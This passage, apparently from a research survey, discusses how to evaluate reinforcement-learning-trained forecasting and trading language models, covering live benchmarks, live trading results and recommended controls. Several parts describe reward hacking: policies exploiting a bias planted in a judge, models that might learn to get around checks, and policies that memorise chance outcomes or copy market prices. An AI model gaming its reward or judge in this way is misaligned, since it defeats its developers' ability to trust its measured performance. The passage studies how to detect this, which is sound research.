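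A model can also match the best humans on ForecastBench without independent analysis, because about half of the question types come with a market price it can copy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared all 527 entrants with those prices. Of the entrants with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 forecasters who only matched the market would produce about 26 significant results by chance at the 5% level.

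FutureX is another live benchmark, with questions about events in politics, sport, technology and other fields. Chai and colleagues report results for the first three weeks of September 2026. Kimi-K2.6 was the most accurate model they tested, at 84.7%, followed by the GRPO version of DeepForecaster at 82.9%. The untrained Qwen model scored 69.2% and random guessing 39.1%.

Live benchmarks rank complete systems, including their search tools and software, so a high rank does not show that a particular reward worked. To test the reward, a developer has to enter the same system with and without it, on the same questions. Chai and colleagues did this for most versions of DeepForecaster, but they missed the ForecastBench deadline for the untrained model with folds. They cannot make that comparison now because a live test cannot be rerun.

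### Live trading tests

Live trading results have been less encouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two large groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The second group also lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

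This evidence is weaker than one would expect from 3,505 agents, because they all traded the same 12 tokens over the same three weeks. They resemble thousands of seeds run on one market history. For a single strategy, 21 days of round-the-clock trading gives a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 4.2. Wang notes that LiveTradeBench, a benchmark for stocks and other assets, ran for 50 days, which gives a standard error of about 2.2. Tests this short can show that an agent breaks rules, trades too much or ignores its instructions, but they can't measure a realistic edge.

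### Controls for a convincing study

Gupta and Joshi end their survey by recommending that RLVR studies report the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and results for both the final and the best saved version of the model. They also recommend several seeds, more than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, and test data from after the model's cutoff. Few studies come close to meeting these recommendations. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

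In a stochastic domain, nobody can record a fully trusted reward, so tests of a remedy have to rely more on other controls. The table shows which of these controls three of the main studies included.

| Control | Sun and colleagues | *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | Chai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple reference | Market index | Market price | Market price, random forecasts |
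| Random-reward run | No | No | No |
| Process scorer not used in training | No | No | No |
| Second domain | US shares, same months | No | Other forecasting questions |

Comparing trained models with the untrained model shows whether training helped at all. In Trade-R1's US test, the untrained model earned more than every trained version, which a comparison of only the trained versions would have missed.

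Comparing a policy with a simple rule shows whether the policy's analysis improved its returns. In Wang's study, a rule that followed price trends earned 19.0% in 2026, while no language model averaged more than 8.1%. The trend rule was the best of five textbook rules, one of which lost 6.5%, so its lead partly reflects selection. Wang's other control avoids this problem by replacing each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should beat half of these random versions on average. The agents beat 54%, and none of the 91 runs had a significant alpha.

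For the random-reward run, a developer could shuffle each day's returns among the shares before training. The rewards would keep their usual size and the market's overall movement, but would no longer show which share was the better choice. Any improvement on the test dates would have to come from something other than the reward's content, as happened when random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics. The shuffled run would also help to measure memorisation, because if its training reward rose as much as in the real run, the policy could have achieved the real increase by memorising chance outcomes. This control requires another training run but no new data.

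A process scorer that was not used in training can show whether the policy's reasoning improved or the policy only learned to score well with one judge. The scorer should differ from the training judge as much as possible, since language models tend to make similar mistakes. It may work without being told what to look for. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one experiment, an auditing agent with no access to the judge identified all six runs in which policies had exploited a bias planted in the judge. The developer should also apply the scorer to a longer training run than the one planned for release. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step and acknowledge that further training might teach the model to get around their checks.

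Changing the evidence is a more direct test, because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. Wang gave two models headlines about the wrong companies. If they had been using the news well, their returns should have fallen. The average change was −2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +1.1, and removing the news changed returns by −0.3 points. Yet the agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. A reward like Trade-R1's is supposed to make a policy base its choices on the news. If it works, swapping the news should reduce that policy's returns more than those of a policy trained on returns alone.

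The second domain should be one where the suspected exploit would fail. Trade-R1's US test changed the country and language but kept the same four months. Both markets rose in those months, so a policy that took more risk could have done well in both. Wang's three periods are a harder test because they include a rally, a long decline and a crash. For example, the trend rule that did well in 2026 lost 5.9% in 2022.

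A simulator can also serve as a second domain, because its designer knows the expected value of every decision. A developer could train one policy with the remedy and another without it, then compare their true rewards. This test can show whether the policy has switched from exploiting lucky outcomes to exploiting the judge, but it can't show that the remedy will make money in a real market.
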